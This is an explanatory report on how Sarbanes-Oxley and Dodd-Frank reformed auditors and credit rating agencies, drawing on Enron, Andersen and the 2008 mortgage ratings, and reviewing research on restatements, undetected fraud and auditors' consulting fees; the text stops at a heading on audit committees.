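# Reforms of auditors and credit rating agencies under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank: what they changed and what the evidence shows

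## What gatekeepers do, how they failed, and what the two laws changed

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the 2008 financial crisis. Among other changes, the two laws rewrote the rules for two kinds of private firm that check companies on investors' behalf: auditors, who examine a company's accounts, and credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and bonds to the public, administers most of these rules. Companies and other entities that sell such securities are called issuers.

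### Gatekeepers and their reputations

Managers know far more about a company's finances than the people who buy its shares. An independent audit helps narrow that gap, according to a notice on audit reports in the Federal Register (2017). Legal scholars call a party in the auditor's position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used "gatekeeper liability" to mean liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. A company needs an auditor's signature to sell shares to the public, so an auditor can stop the sale by refusing to sign.

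Kraakman defines gatekeepers by their power to refuse. Twenty years later, the law professor John Coffee emphasized their reputation. *Gatekeeper Failures* (Fox 2008) quotes his definition of a gatekeeper as a "reputational intermediary" who assures investors of the quality of what the issuer tells them. Coffee's 2006 book, *Gatekeepers*, lists four such professions: auditors, attorneys, securities analysts and credit rating agencies. Unlike whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing to the authorities or the public, gatekeepers can simply decline to go on, and often do so quietly.

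The classic argument for trusting a gatekeeper paid by the company it vouches for is that it has more to lose than to gain by bending the rules for one client. Coffee told Multinational Monitor (2002) that an audit firm 20 or 30 years earlier might have had 1,000 clients, each providing between 0.1 and 1 percent of its revenue. By bending the rules for one of them, the firm could gain no more than that share, and if the truth came out, it would damage its standing with all the others. Suppose a client provides 0.5 percent of the firm's revenue, and exposure would lose the firm a tenth of its other business for a year. The firm should then expect to lose by bending the rules if the chance of exposure is above about one in twenty.

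Gatekeeping works only under certain conditions, which Cunningham (2007) sets out in *Beyond Liability*. Companies must be unable to bypass the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper must be able to get the company to correct its reports, and must be an outsider with enough other clients that no single client's fee could bribe it. Many people thought that auditors met these conditions. In 1990 the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook called a reputation for honesty an accountant's "greatest asset", and Cunningham cites a 1988 article which held that reputation was enough to make auditors' liability to third parties unnecessary. The profession agreed, and Philip Laskawy, a former chairman of the audit firm Ernst & Young, argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms* that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee,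 because the firm's name mattered too much.

The theory doesn't specify whose good opinion a gatekeeper needs. Gatekeepers should answer to investors, but investors are too numerous and scattered to hire them. Managers hired and fired them instead. According to Fox's summary of Coffee, this made gatekeepers beholden to the managers who paid them.

### What an audit opinion and a credit rating mean

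In a clean, or unqualified, opinion, the auditor concludes that the financial statements as a whole give a fair picture "in all material respects" under the accounting rules. That wording comes from *AS 3101*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee auditors. "Material" means large enough to matter to an investor, so smaller errors may remain. The auditor also offers only "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty. Auditors check a selection of transactions and judge the rest from it, which an older form of report in the PCAOB's standards described as examining evidence "on a test basis".

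A clean opinion is therefore no guarantee against fraud, and Cunningham notes that the profession long resisted committing to look for it. A clean opinion also does not endorse the company's strategy or share price. An auditor with objections can instead use the reports covered by PCAOB's *AS 3105*. It can issue a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for a stated matter, or state that it cannot give an opinion. The SEC generally does not accept accounts with such reservations from public companies, so an auditor's threat to withhold a clean opinion carries weight.

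A credit rating is also an opinion, given as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. The scale runs from AAA down to D, for a borrower in default, and varies slightly between agencies. Grades of BBB- and above count as "investment grade", and many funds are allowed to hold little or nothing rated lower. The agency mostly takes the issuer's figures as given, without auditing them, and forms a view about the future. It offers no view on whether a bond is cheap or easy to resell, and even a AAA bond carries some chance of loss.

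Auditors vouch for a company's statements about itself and have duties set by statute and professional standards. Rating agencies publish their own statements, and when Cunningham wrote in 2007, they typically had no comparable legal duty.

### Enron, Andersen and WorldCom

Enron was a Houston energy company whose reported revenue grew from $13.3 billion in 1996 to $100.8 billion in 2000, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*. Much of its apparent health came from accounting. Enron booked gas contracts at estimated market values, which left room for manipulation, and it moved debts and poor assets into partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet. Accounting rules then allowed this if an independent outsider held a small stake in the partnership. In one case, the outsider had nothing at risk because Enron had guaranteed the stake, and the auditor missed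 the guarantee.

That auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, which kept a whole floor of auditors at Enron all year, the Journal of Accountancy reported. In the fall of 2001, Enron admitted that its accounts since 1997 were unreliable and cut its past profits by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2. The other gatekeepers had done no better. By Coffee's account, only one of the some 20 securities analysts who followed Enron advised selling before the collapse. The two largest rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, rated Enron's debt investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy.

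According to the Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron's board, the company paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services in 2000. Andersen took in more than $8 billion worldwide that year, so Enron accounted for about 0.6 percent of its revenue. Coffee thought an auditor of the old kind had little reason to give way to a client that small, so the case fits the reputation theory badly.

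The prospect of higher fees from Enron is part of the explanation. Fox News (2015), citing documents obtained by House investigators, reported that Andersen partners met in February 2001, discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, estimated that Enron could eventually pay $100 million a year, and decided that they could manage the risk. Audit fees grew slowly, but consulting fees could grow fast, and clients' managers decided who got the consulting work. A second explanation is that Enron was a small client for Andersen as a whole but a very large one for the Houston partners who served it. Cunningham lists this split between partners' and firms' incentives among the causes scholars have proposed, along with consulting and the small number of large audit firms.

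In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee argued that during the 1990s gatekeepers came to stand to lose less and gain more by going along with managers. The Supreme Court had ended investors' suits against those who aid a securities fraud, and a 1995 law made it harder to sue auditors and usually limited their liability to a share of the damages. Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, rose from 158 in 1998 to 233 in 2000 by Andersen's count. Coffee read the trend as a sign of growing conflicts of interest, but the count alone doesn't show why the errors occurred.

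Andersen did suffer the ruin that the theory predicts. In June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, after its staff had destroyed Enron papers as the SEC began its inquiry. The firm gave up its licenses, and other national firms bought most of its practices, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, too late to save the business. It is hard to separate the effect of lost reputation from that of the criminal charge, but in either case the prospect of ruin had not kept the Houston office honest.

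WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, was a simpler case. It paid other carriers to use their lines, which is an ordinary operating expense, but recorded part of that expense as investment. Companies deduct the cost of an investment from profits over many years, so WorldCom's current profits looked far higher than they were. In June 2002 the company disclosed $3.8 billion of such entries, and the known misstatement later grew to about $11 billion. In July it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. President George W. Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley nine days later.

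Before 2002, nobody outside the profession seriously checked auditors' work. Auditors answered to state licensing boards and to lightly enforced self-regulation (Coates and Srinivasan 2014, *SOX after Ten Years*). A part-time Public Oversight Board oversaw them from 1978, but audit firms dominated it and it had little authority. The main check was peer review, in which one firm examined another's quality controls every three years. Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a clean report in its last review, and Andersen published the report about a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

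### The AAA mortgage securities

Rating agencies faced little new regulation after Enron. Their own failure came a few years later, with securities built from mortgages. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the payments in layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, the next layer took the losses after that, and the top layer lost money only if many borrowers defaulted together. An agency could therefore give an AAA rating to the top layer of a pool of quite risky loans. The rating depended on the agency's estimate of how likely borrowers were to default at the same time, and the agencies based those estimates largely on data from years when house prices were rising across the country.

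Prices then fell nearly everywhere at once. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to a 2011 report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Banks and funds around the world had treated these securities as almost free of risk.

The conditions for reputation to work were weaker for rating agencies than for auditors. The bank that arranged a security chose and paid the agency that rated it (the issuer-pays model). A fairly small group of banks brought repeat business, so an agency that displeased one of them risked losing a stream of fees. Investors had few alternatives because three agencies (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) issued nearly all the ratings. Barnett (2011) argues in *Intermediaries Revisited* that mature certification markets tend to end up with a few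 providers, protected from competition by switching costs and the difficulty of judging their work. The barriers that make a certifier's reputation valuable also give it less reason to maintain that reputation.

Congress had already created the first registration system for rating agencies with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. An agency that wanted official recognition had to register with the SEC, publish its general methods and performance record, and submit to examination. The act barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC's rules under the act took effect in June 2007, when many of the worst mortgage securities were already on the market.

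### What Congress changed

Sarbanes-Oxley put a new overseer above the auditors. The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation with public duties. The SEC appoints its five directors, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its budget and rules, while public companies and audit firms pay for it through fees. The law's main provisions on gatekeepers and on the accounts they check are these:

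- Firms that audit public companies must register with the PCAOB, which sets their standards, inspects their work and can discipline them.
- An audit firm may not sell its audit clients most kinds of consulting, part of what the law calls non-audit services.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over the client after five years, although the firm may stay.
- The audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
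- The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify the company's reports.
- Under Section 404, managers must assess each year whether the company's internal controls, its procedures for keeping the accounts accurate, are working. Section 404(b) adds the auditor's own opinion on those controls, known as attestation.

Dodd-Frank is a far longer law, mostly about banks and derivatives. It eased one of the burdens of 2002 and turned to the rating agencies:

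- Companies whose public float, the market value of the shares that insiders do not hold, is below $75 million are permanently exempt from Section 404(b). Their managers must still make the yearly assessment.
- People who give the SEC original information about violations can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in a successful case with penalties above $1 million, and the law protects employees from retaliation.
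- The SEC must run an Office of Credit Ratings, examine every registered agency once a year, and write rules on conflicts of interest and on the disclosure of methods and past performance.
- Investors face a lower hurdle when they sue a rating agency, and agencies lost a special exemption from liability for ratings that issuers quote in their offering documents.
- Federal regulators had to strip credit ratings out of their rules and find other measures of creditworthiness.
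- The SEC had to study whether a public or private body should assign agencies to rate complex securities, in place of the issuer's choice.

Neither law changed who pays the gatekeepers. A company still pays its auditor, though independent directors now appoint it. Congress also let issuers keep choosing and paying their rating agencies while the SEC studied alternatives.

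## How to tell whether a reform improved checking

If the reforms of 2002 and 2010 improved checking, fewer companies should have published materially wrong accounts with an auditor's approval, and fewer weak bonds should have carried high ratings. Researchers cannot count the wrong accounts directly, because errors that auditors miss often go unnoticed by everyone else, so they use indirect measures. *A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) found many such measures in use and little guidance on choosing among them.

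### Restatements

If a company has to correct (restate) accounts that its auditor approved, the approval was wrong. Christensen et al. (2016) asked auditors and investors how they judge audits, and report that restatements may be the most readily available sign of a poor audit.

Two studies tested this and other measures against more direct evidence. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, used the faults that the SEC and investors' lawyers alleged against auditors in 141 enforcement actions and 153 lawsuits. Of 14 common measures, restatements did best, predicting all six of the most frequent allegations, such as gathering too little evidence. Part of that match may arise because a restatement often prompts the lawsuit. Aobdia, in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, used confidential results from the PCAOB's inspections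 and from audit firms' inspections of their own work. Only three of 15 measures were linked to both: restatements, audit fees, and reporting profits at or just above zero. The two studies disagree about small profits, since Rajgopal and colleagues found fewer alleged faults at companies that reported them.

American audits have improved a great deal when judged by restatements. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The State of Audit Quality* that about 8.5 percent of the audited accounts for 2005 later needed a serious restatement. The share fell below 5 percent by 2007 and to between 1 and 2 percent in recent years. They treat 5 percent as the most a sound audit market should produce, and conclude that audit quality is historically high.

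The count also depends on how companies label their errors. If an error was material to the old accounts, the company must withdraw and reissue them, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. If it was not, the company can revise the old figures in its next report (a "little r"). Managers make the first judgment, and they have reasons to prefer a revision, since a restatement can depress the share price and cost executives part of their pay (Thompson, *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?*, 2019). The published study, *Reporting misstatements as revisions* (Thompson, 2023), found that 29 percent of revisions looked suspect by the usual tests of materiality. The SEC's acting chief accountant complained that some companies' analyses "appear to be biased" toward finding an error immaterial, according to Radical Compliance's *An SEC Statement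 on Restatements*.

Reissued accounts made up most restatements in 2005 but only 24.3 percent in 2020, according to Cooley PubCo's *Corp Fin Chief Accountant addresses restatements* (2022). Relabeling can't explain the whole decline in reissued accounts, because total restatements, with or without reissued accounts, were 81 percent lower in 2020 than at their peak in 2006.

A new interpretation of a single accounting rule can also distort the number of restatements. In 2021 restatements rose 289 percent to 1,470, according to Mondaq's *What happened with financial restatements in 2021*. The increase came from blank-check companies, which raise money before looking for a business to buy, after the SEC disagreed with how most of them classified their shares. Without these companies, restatements fell by 10 percent.

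### The frauds nobody finds

Every count of known errors or frauds has a more basic flaw. The number of known cases equals the number committed multiplied by the share discovered, and a reform of checking is likely to change both.

The number of known frauds can rise even when a reform improves checking. If 100 frauds occur and a third are caught, the public learns of 33. If a reform then deters some managers, cutting the number of frauds to 80, and raises the detection rate to half, the public learns of 40. Known fraud has risen by about a fifth, although actual fraud has fallen by a fifth and undetected fraud has dropped from 67 cases to 40. Known fraud can also fall when checking grows lax, since fraud might rise to 120 cases while detection falls to a quarter, and the public would learn of only 30.

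Restatements surged after Sarbanes-Oxley and then fell just as sharply. Coates and Srinivasan report that researchers mostly attribute the surge to greater vigilance. The later fall could reflect cleaner accounts, a less thorough search for errors, or both, and the number of restatements alone doesn't show which.

That requires an estimate of the share that goes undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate it. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also had reason to scrutinize these companies. The study covers American companies with more than $750 million in assets, of which 353 were former Andersen clients and 2,404 were clients of other auditors. It counts frauds that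 began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

The method assumes that fraud had been equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. The rate found among those clients is then the true rate. Dividing the rate found at other companies by this true rate gives the share of fraud that normally comes to light. For example, if fraud came to light at 3 percent of Andersen's former clients and 1 percent of other companies, the normal detection rate would be one third.

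The estimated share of frauds that come to light was 29 percent based on frauds that auditors exposed, 34 percent based on restatements, 47 percent based on investors' fraud suits and 52 percent based on SEC enforcement actions. The preferred estimate, 33 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45, combines auditor-exposed frauds with restatements, the types that new auditors were best placed to find. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. These frauds are alleged, since the companies settled the cases before any verdict. Dividing 3.4 percent by 0.33 gives an estimated true rate of about 10 percent.

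Dyck and colleagues tested the first assumption in several ways. On eight measures for 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. In 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had passed, detected fraud was again about equally common in both groups. The second assumption is surely too strong, but if it is false, even more fraud goes undetected. The estimate of undetected fraud could also be too high, because nervous new auditors may have insisted on correcting accounts that another firm would have accepted. The figure for auditor-exposed fraud rests on only 21 cases.

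Doxey and colleagues doubt that so much misreporting stays hidden today. They cite a study of 6,702 company-years in which the SEC questioned a company about its filings, only 211 of which seemed to lead to a restatement. They also count 4,412 audits that PCAOB inspectors found deficient, compared with 233 restatements that the inspections uncovered. But neither SEC staff nor inspectors redo the audit, so the small number of restatements is weak evidence that errors are rare. Surveys are also inconclusive. In one, no executive admitted to accounting fraud when asked directly, while indirect questioning implied a rate of 12.4 percent over five years, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

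If only a third of material errors surface, the recent misstatement rate of 1 to 2 percent implies a true rate of 3 to 6 percent, which may or may not meet Doxey and colleagues' own 5 percent standard. However, the one-third estimate comes from the years around 2001, and there is no equally good estimate for the present.

### Other measures and how they mislead

Restatements and frauds are rare, so many researchers look for signs of manipulation in ordinary accounts. Profit differs from cash received because accountants make adjustments called accruals. For example, a company that sells on credit records the sale at once and subtracts an estimate of the amount customers will never pay. Researchers predict a normal level of accruals from measures such as a company's sales growth and how much equipment it owns. They call the difference between actual and predicted accruals discretionary accruals,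 and treat it as the part of profit that depends on management's estimates. A large difference may mean that managers are manipulating the figures, or only that the formula fits an unusual business badly.

Managers can also hit a profit target without changing the estimates, by cutting research spending or by making more goods than they can sell, which spreads the factory's fixed cost over more units. Coates and Srinivasan review a study that found that manipulation through accruals rose from 1987 to 2002 and then dropped, while manipulation through decisions like these, which had been declining, began to rise. Looking only at accruals would therefore overstate the improvement. Tests of accruals against known bad audits have also given mixed results. In an earlier version of his study, Aobdia found that discretionary accruals predicted PCAOB findings. Rajgopal and colleagues tested total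 accruals, a cruder measure, and found that it predicted only one of the six common allegations once they included all the other measures.

Share prices are evidence of what investors believe. If investors trust reported profits, a given earnings surprise should move the price further, so researchers estimate the price change per unit of surprise. The response also depends on the company's risk, its growth prospects and how much of the news had already leaked out. Investors can also trust bad accounts, as many of Enron's investors did. One study in Coates and Srinivasan's review found that the market stopped paying a premium after 2002 for companies that met analysts' forecasts. Investors had perhaps become warier of companies that hit their targets, but this is weak evidence of whether the accounts were more accurate.

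In a going-concern warning, an auditor expresses substantial doubt that a company can stay in business over roughly the next year. An auditor can err by warning about a company that survives or by staying silent about one that fails. Deloitte gave the investment bank Bear Stearns a clean report about six weeks before the bank collapsed in March 2008. The number of warnings is a poor measure of auditors' willingness to warn, because it also depends on which clients they have. Dyck and colleagues discuss a 2007 study of former Andersen clients that moved to one of the four largest audit firms. Among large companies, 5.6 percent of the former Andersen clients received a warning, compared with 2.3 percent of the firms' other clients. Among small companies, the former Andersen clients received fewer warnings, at 6.2 percent compared with 14.5 percent. This is probably because the big firms accepted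 nearly all of Andersen's large clients but only the healthiest of the small ones.

Disclosures of material weaknesses, the serious control flaws reported under Section 404, are just as ambiguous. Auditors judged a company's controls ineffective in 16.9 percent of their opinions in 2005 but only 2.4 percent in 2010. Companies may have fixed their controls, but the PCAOB also relaxed its standard for these audits in 2007, so auditors may have found fewer weaknesses because they tested less.

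Ratings can be tested against outcomes, because a borrower eventually pays or defaults. The usual test is whether low-rated borrowers default more often than high-rated ones. In a boom hardly anyone defaults, so careless ratings look as good as careful ones. Ratings of the mortgage securities of 2006 passed this test until house prices fell. The result also depends on the date of the ratings used. Enron lost its investment grade only just before it failed, so its rating would count as a success if measured on the final day but a failure if measured a year earlier. An agency can also catch more defaults by downgrading everyone, but this produces many false alarms.

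### Why the effects of 2002 are so hard to isolate

Even with a perfect measure of checking, a researcher would have to show that the law caused any change in it. Audit fees were already rising before 2002, and Sarbanes-Oxley took effect during a market slump, just after Andersen's collapse had frightened the other audit firms. At about the same time, the stock exchanges tightened their own rules for company boards, and the SEC received more money and pursued larger companies. Investors who had lost money on Enron and WorldCom would probably have demanded more careful accounts even without the new law.

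The law also covered nearly every listed company at once, which left few comparable companies outside it. Its provisions were enacted together, so a study that attributes an improvement to the law still can't show whether the inspections, the audit committees or the ban on consulting produced it.

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on Sarbanes-Oxley. They found that financial reporting seemed to have improved after 2002, but that the evidence tying the improvement to the law was weak. They declined to state a net cost or benefit. Direct costs such as audit fees are fairly easy to add up, but in their judgment the benefits, and indirect costs such as lost risk-taking, are at least ten times harder to estimate. Valuing the benefits would require knowing how much fraud there was, how much of it the law prevented, and what each fraud costs investors and everyone else. They concluded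 that the research had left scholars' prior beliefs about the law, favorable or hostile, largely unchanged.

Some researchers tried to estimate the overall effect of Sarbanes-Oxley by watching share prices as the bill moved through Congress. If investors expected the law to do more good than harm, prices should have risen on news that it would pass. One study found that they fell, and at least three others found that they rose. The studies chose different dates, and unrelated news broke on some of them. Share prices also reflected only what investors expected in 2002, when they could not have foreseen how regulators would later soften the rules.

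Dyck and colleagues calculate how much fraud Sarbanes-Oxley would have to prevent to pay for itself. They estimate that fraud destroyed about 1.6 percent of the value of American public companies each year, or $254 billion in 2004, and take the law's yearly compliance cost as $19.9 billion. The law would then break even if it lowered the share of companies committing fraud by about one percentage point, from 10 percent to 9. That is a small reduction, but the calculation depends on a disputed estimate of hidden fraud, and nobody has measured whether the law achieved it.

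### Designs that do better

The simplest design compares companies before and after a reform, but the result includes the effects of everything else that changed. A better design subtracts the change at companies that the reform did not cover. If misstatements fall by three percentage points at covered companies and by one point at the others, the estimated effect is two points. This estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have changed by similar amounts without the reform. Two studies found that American companies cut investment after 2002 relative to British companies, or to British and Canadian ones, and attributed the decline to Sarbanes-Oxley. A later study found that the decline had begun by 1999, and that small American companies exempt from Section 404 had cut investment by a similar amount.

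Three kinds of design give a closer comparison:

- **Thresholds.** When a rule applies only above a certain size, companies just above the line should closely resemble those just below it. Studies of Section 404 use the $75 million line in this way. The result holds only for companies near the line, and companies that hold down their size to escape the rule can spoil the comparison.
- **Staggered starts.** When a rule reaches different companies at different times, those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The PCAOB's inspections of foreign auditors began in this way. Section 404 also reached foreign companies listed in the United States later than large American ones. One study found that analysts' forecasts for European companies of this kind became more accurate, compared with similar companies not listed there, only once the rule applied to them. Several separate start dates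 are better than one, because a single outside event is unlikely to coincide with them all.
- **Randomized trials.** Chance decides who comes under the rule, so the groups should differ only by luck. The SEC did something close to this in 2005, when it tested the removal of some limits on short selling. It ranked the 3,000 stocks in a broad index by trading volume and lifted the limits for every third one.

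Coates and Srinivasan urged regulators to introduce more rules in this way. Congress did not do so with the auditing reforms. The best-known randomized trial of gatekeepers' incentives studied pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

A study with a good comparison group can still mislead if it uses a bad measure. For example, if a reform makes auditors search harder, restatements may rise at the covered companies even in a perfectly randomized trial. The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by sending independent teams to measure the pollution again, so they could compare each auditor's report with the true figure. Nobody has done the equivalent for a large sample of American company accounts.

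## Limiting what else an auditor may sell and who may hire it

Sarbanes-Oxley tried to make auditors more independent of the companies they check. An auditor is independent if it has no financial or personal tie to a client that would bias the audit. As the SEC official Munter (2022) emphasized, US rules require independence in appearance as well as in fact, so a tie can break the rules even if it never changes an audit opinion. Congress dealt with two ties in particular: the other work that audit firms sold to their clients, and managers' power to choose the auditor.

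### What the rules forbid and allow

Section 201 bars an auditor from selling eight kinds of service to a company while auditing it, and lets the PCAOB add others. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003) sets out the detailed rules, which follow from three principles: an auditor may not act as the client's management, audit its own work or argue the client's case.

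| Banned service | The conflict |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | The firm would audit its own entries |
| Designing or installing financial information systems | The firm would audit figures from a system it had built |
| Valuations, and opinions on whether the price in a deal is fair | The firm would audit its own estimates |
| Actuarial work, such as estimating an insurer's future claims | The firm would audit its own estimates |
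| Running the client's internal audit | The firm would become part of the controls it relies on |
| Management and recruitment | The firm would have a stake in its own decisions and in the people it chose |
| Brokerage, investment advice and investment banking | The firm would have a stake in how the client's shares or investments perform |
| Legal work, and expert work unrelated to the audit | The firm would become the client's advocate |

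An auditor that finds an error in books its own firm kept has a reason to stay quiet, because raising the error could lose the firm the bookkeeping contract and invite a lawsuit. The SEC makes an exception for the first five services in the table if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not cover their results. The SEC had already restricted many of these services in November 2000, but with more exceptions, such as one that let auditors run the internal audits of smaller companies.

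Most tax work stayed legal. An auditor may prepare a client's tax returns, plan its taxes and advise on them, but may not represent it in a tax court. The SEC told audit committees to scrutinize any transaction that the auditor proposed and that may have no business purpose except avoiding tax. Auditors may recommend improvements to a client's internal controls but may not design the controls. Audit firms may sell any of the banned services to companies they do not audit. US law does not cap fees for permitted services, whereas the European Union does.

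Section 202 requires the audit committee to approve permitted services in advance. The committee can approve each job or write detailed policies that cover particular services, but it can't hand the decision to managers. It may approve a job late if nobody recognized it as non-audit work at the outset, and if all such jobs total no more than 5 percent of what the company pays the auditor that year.

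Under Section 301, stock exchanges must refuse to list a company unless independent directors on its audit committee appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The committee must also have the authority to hire its own advisers and procedures for handling complaints about the accounts, according to Feiman, Gordon and colleagues, in *SEC Adopts New Rule on Listing Standards for Audit Committees*.

Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company if a member of the audit team takes a senior finance post there, such as finance chief, too soon. The law sets the wait at one year, but the SEC counts it in audit cycles, so it can last nearly two calendar years. In one of the SEC's examples, someone who last worked on the audit on March 24, 2003 had to wait until March 11, 2005. The rule also covers board seats, but it exempts junior staff who spent ten hours or less on the audit.

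The SEC went beyond what Congress had asked for and barred audit firms from paying an audit partner for selling other services to that partner's own audit clients. The rule addresses part of the problem at Andersen's Houston office. Partners may still share in the whole firm's profits, including those from consulting.

### Whether consulting fees harm audits

Since February 2001, companies have had to publish what they pay their auditors, and the first figures were far higher than regulators expected. The SEC had relied on data suggesting that just over a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditor. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reported that more than 95 percent of a sample of 3,074 companies bought such services, which accounted for about half of what the average company paid its auditor. Sustainability Reports'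 *IRRC Finds Companies Pay High Proportion of Non-Audit Related Fees to Auditors* noted that General Motors paid Deloitte & Touche $96 million, including $77 million for non-audit services.

Selling consulting services to an audit client could make the audit worse or better. An auditor with a large consulting contract has more to lose by angering the client, but the consultants may learn things about the business that help the auditors find errors.

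Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, linked high non-audit fees to signs of manipulated profits. They studied the same 3,074 companies, all outside the financial sector, which disclosed their fees between February and June 2001. They looked at companies whose profits landed within a penny per share of analysts' forecasts, reasoning that managers about to miss by a penny have a strong reason to inflate profits. Companies that paid high non-audit fees were less likely to fall just short and more likely to meet the forecast or beat it by a penny. A typical company's chance of meeting the forecast or beating it by a penny was 8 percent higher in the top quarter of companies than in the bottom quarter, ranked by the share of fees that went to non-audit work. High-fee companies also had larger discretionary accruals,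 a possible sign of manipulated profits. But the researchers found no link between the fees and meeting another common target, a slight rise in profit over the previous year.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, repeated the tests with different methods and got different results. They adjusted accruals for each company's performance. The adjustment matters because a fast-growing company may hire more consultants and also record large accruals for ordinary reasons, such as more sales on credit. It changed the results for accruals. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts, and concluded that there was no systematic evidence that auditors gave way to clients that bought more consulting.

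Both papers infer bias from patterns in reported profits. A going-concern warning is a more direct test because the auditor writes it, usually against the client's wishes. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant association between auditors' willingness to issue these warnings and their non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They suggest that fear of lawsuits and reputational damage outweighed any gain from withholding a warning.

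Restatements were the best measure of audit quality when researchers checked such measures against known audit failures, so the study that used them deserves the most weight. *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared auditors' fees for each type of service at companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with those at similar companies that did not. Fees for two services that Congress banned, financial systems design and internal audit work, had no significant link with more restatements. Fees for unspecified services did show some link. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax work had fewer restatements, mostly among larger companies. Auditors may learn something useful about the accounts from tax work, or careful companies may prefer to buy it from their auditor.

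The tax result supports the decision to leave that work legal. But many companies still cut or ended the tax work they bought from their auditors to look more independent, according to CPA Practice Advisor. If tax work does help auditors find errors, these companies may have made their audits slightly worse.

Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* examined 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013 and again found no significant relation between non-audit fees and warnings. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher non-audit fees issued fewer warnings but also made fewer mistakes about which companies to warn. The greater accuracy suggests that these auditors knew their clients better, though issuing fewer warnings would by itself look like bias.

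### Romano's charge and the replies

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, the law professor Roberta Romano (2005) argued that research of this kind, available in 2002, suggested that several of the law's requirements would not work, and that Congress either missed or disregarded it. The provisions she criticized included the ban on consulting and the rule on audit committees, but not the creation of the PCAOB.

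Romano traced both requirements to campaigns that began long before Enron. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and the SEC had pursued the idea in 1999 and 2000. The scandals, a falling stock market and an approaching election gave advocates their chance, while the collapse of Andersen weakened the accountants who would normally have resisted. She thought Congress could have required disclosure instead, or made the rules defaults that companies could opt out of.

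Romano expects a lot of Congress, given the evidence available when it passed the law. Companies had been publishing their fees for less than 18 months, and neither Ashbaugh and colleagues nor Kinney and colleagues had yet published their results. Frankel and colleagues, whose paper came out in the same year as the law, had found signs of harm. *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* (Spence and Prentice, 2007) challenged Romano's view, which had by then become the received wisdom.

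Another argument for the ban is that it protects the appearance of independence. If investors stop trusting auditors, companies may have to pay more to raise money, even if the audits are sound. In a case that the SEC cited, the Supreme Court said that if investors saw the auditor as the client's advocate, "the value of the audit function itself might well be lost." DeFond and Zhang's 2014 review found that high non-audit fees tended to go with lower investor confidence, judged by measures such as borrowing costs, but usually not with worse audits. But Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando write that research on disclosure rules before 2002 produced little evidence that markets valued information about auditors' consulting fees. And if the problem is appearance alone, disclosure may be enough, since investors can then judge the fees for themselves.

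A more serious weakness of the fee studies is that they count fees already paid, while an auditor may care more about fees it hopes to win. Suppose two companies each pay their auditors $1 million for the audit. The first also pays its auditor $1 million for consulting. The second buys no consulting but is deciding whom to hire for a $5 million project. The studies would treat the second company's auditor as less conflicted, although it has more to gain by pleasing managers. Andersen's partners had hoped that Enron's fees would roughly double. If hopes like these drive bias, a study of current fees could miss even a large bias. Under the ban, an auditor can no longer hope to sell the forbidden services to an audit client, but it can still hope for more tax work.

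The research therefore only weakly supports the claim that consulting fees damaged the typical audit, but it can't rule out damage in a few important cases. It also doesn't measure the ban's effect, since most of these studies compare companies with high and low fees at a given time.

### Independent audit committees

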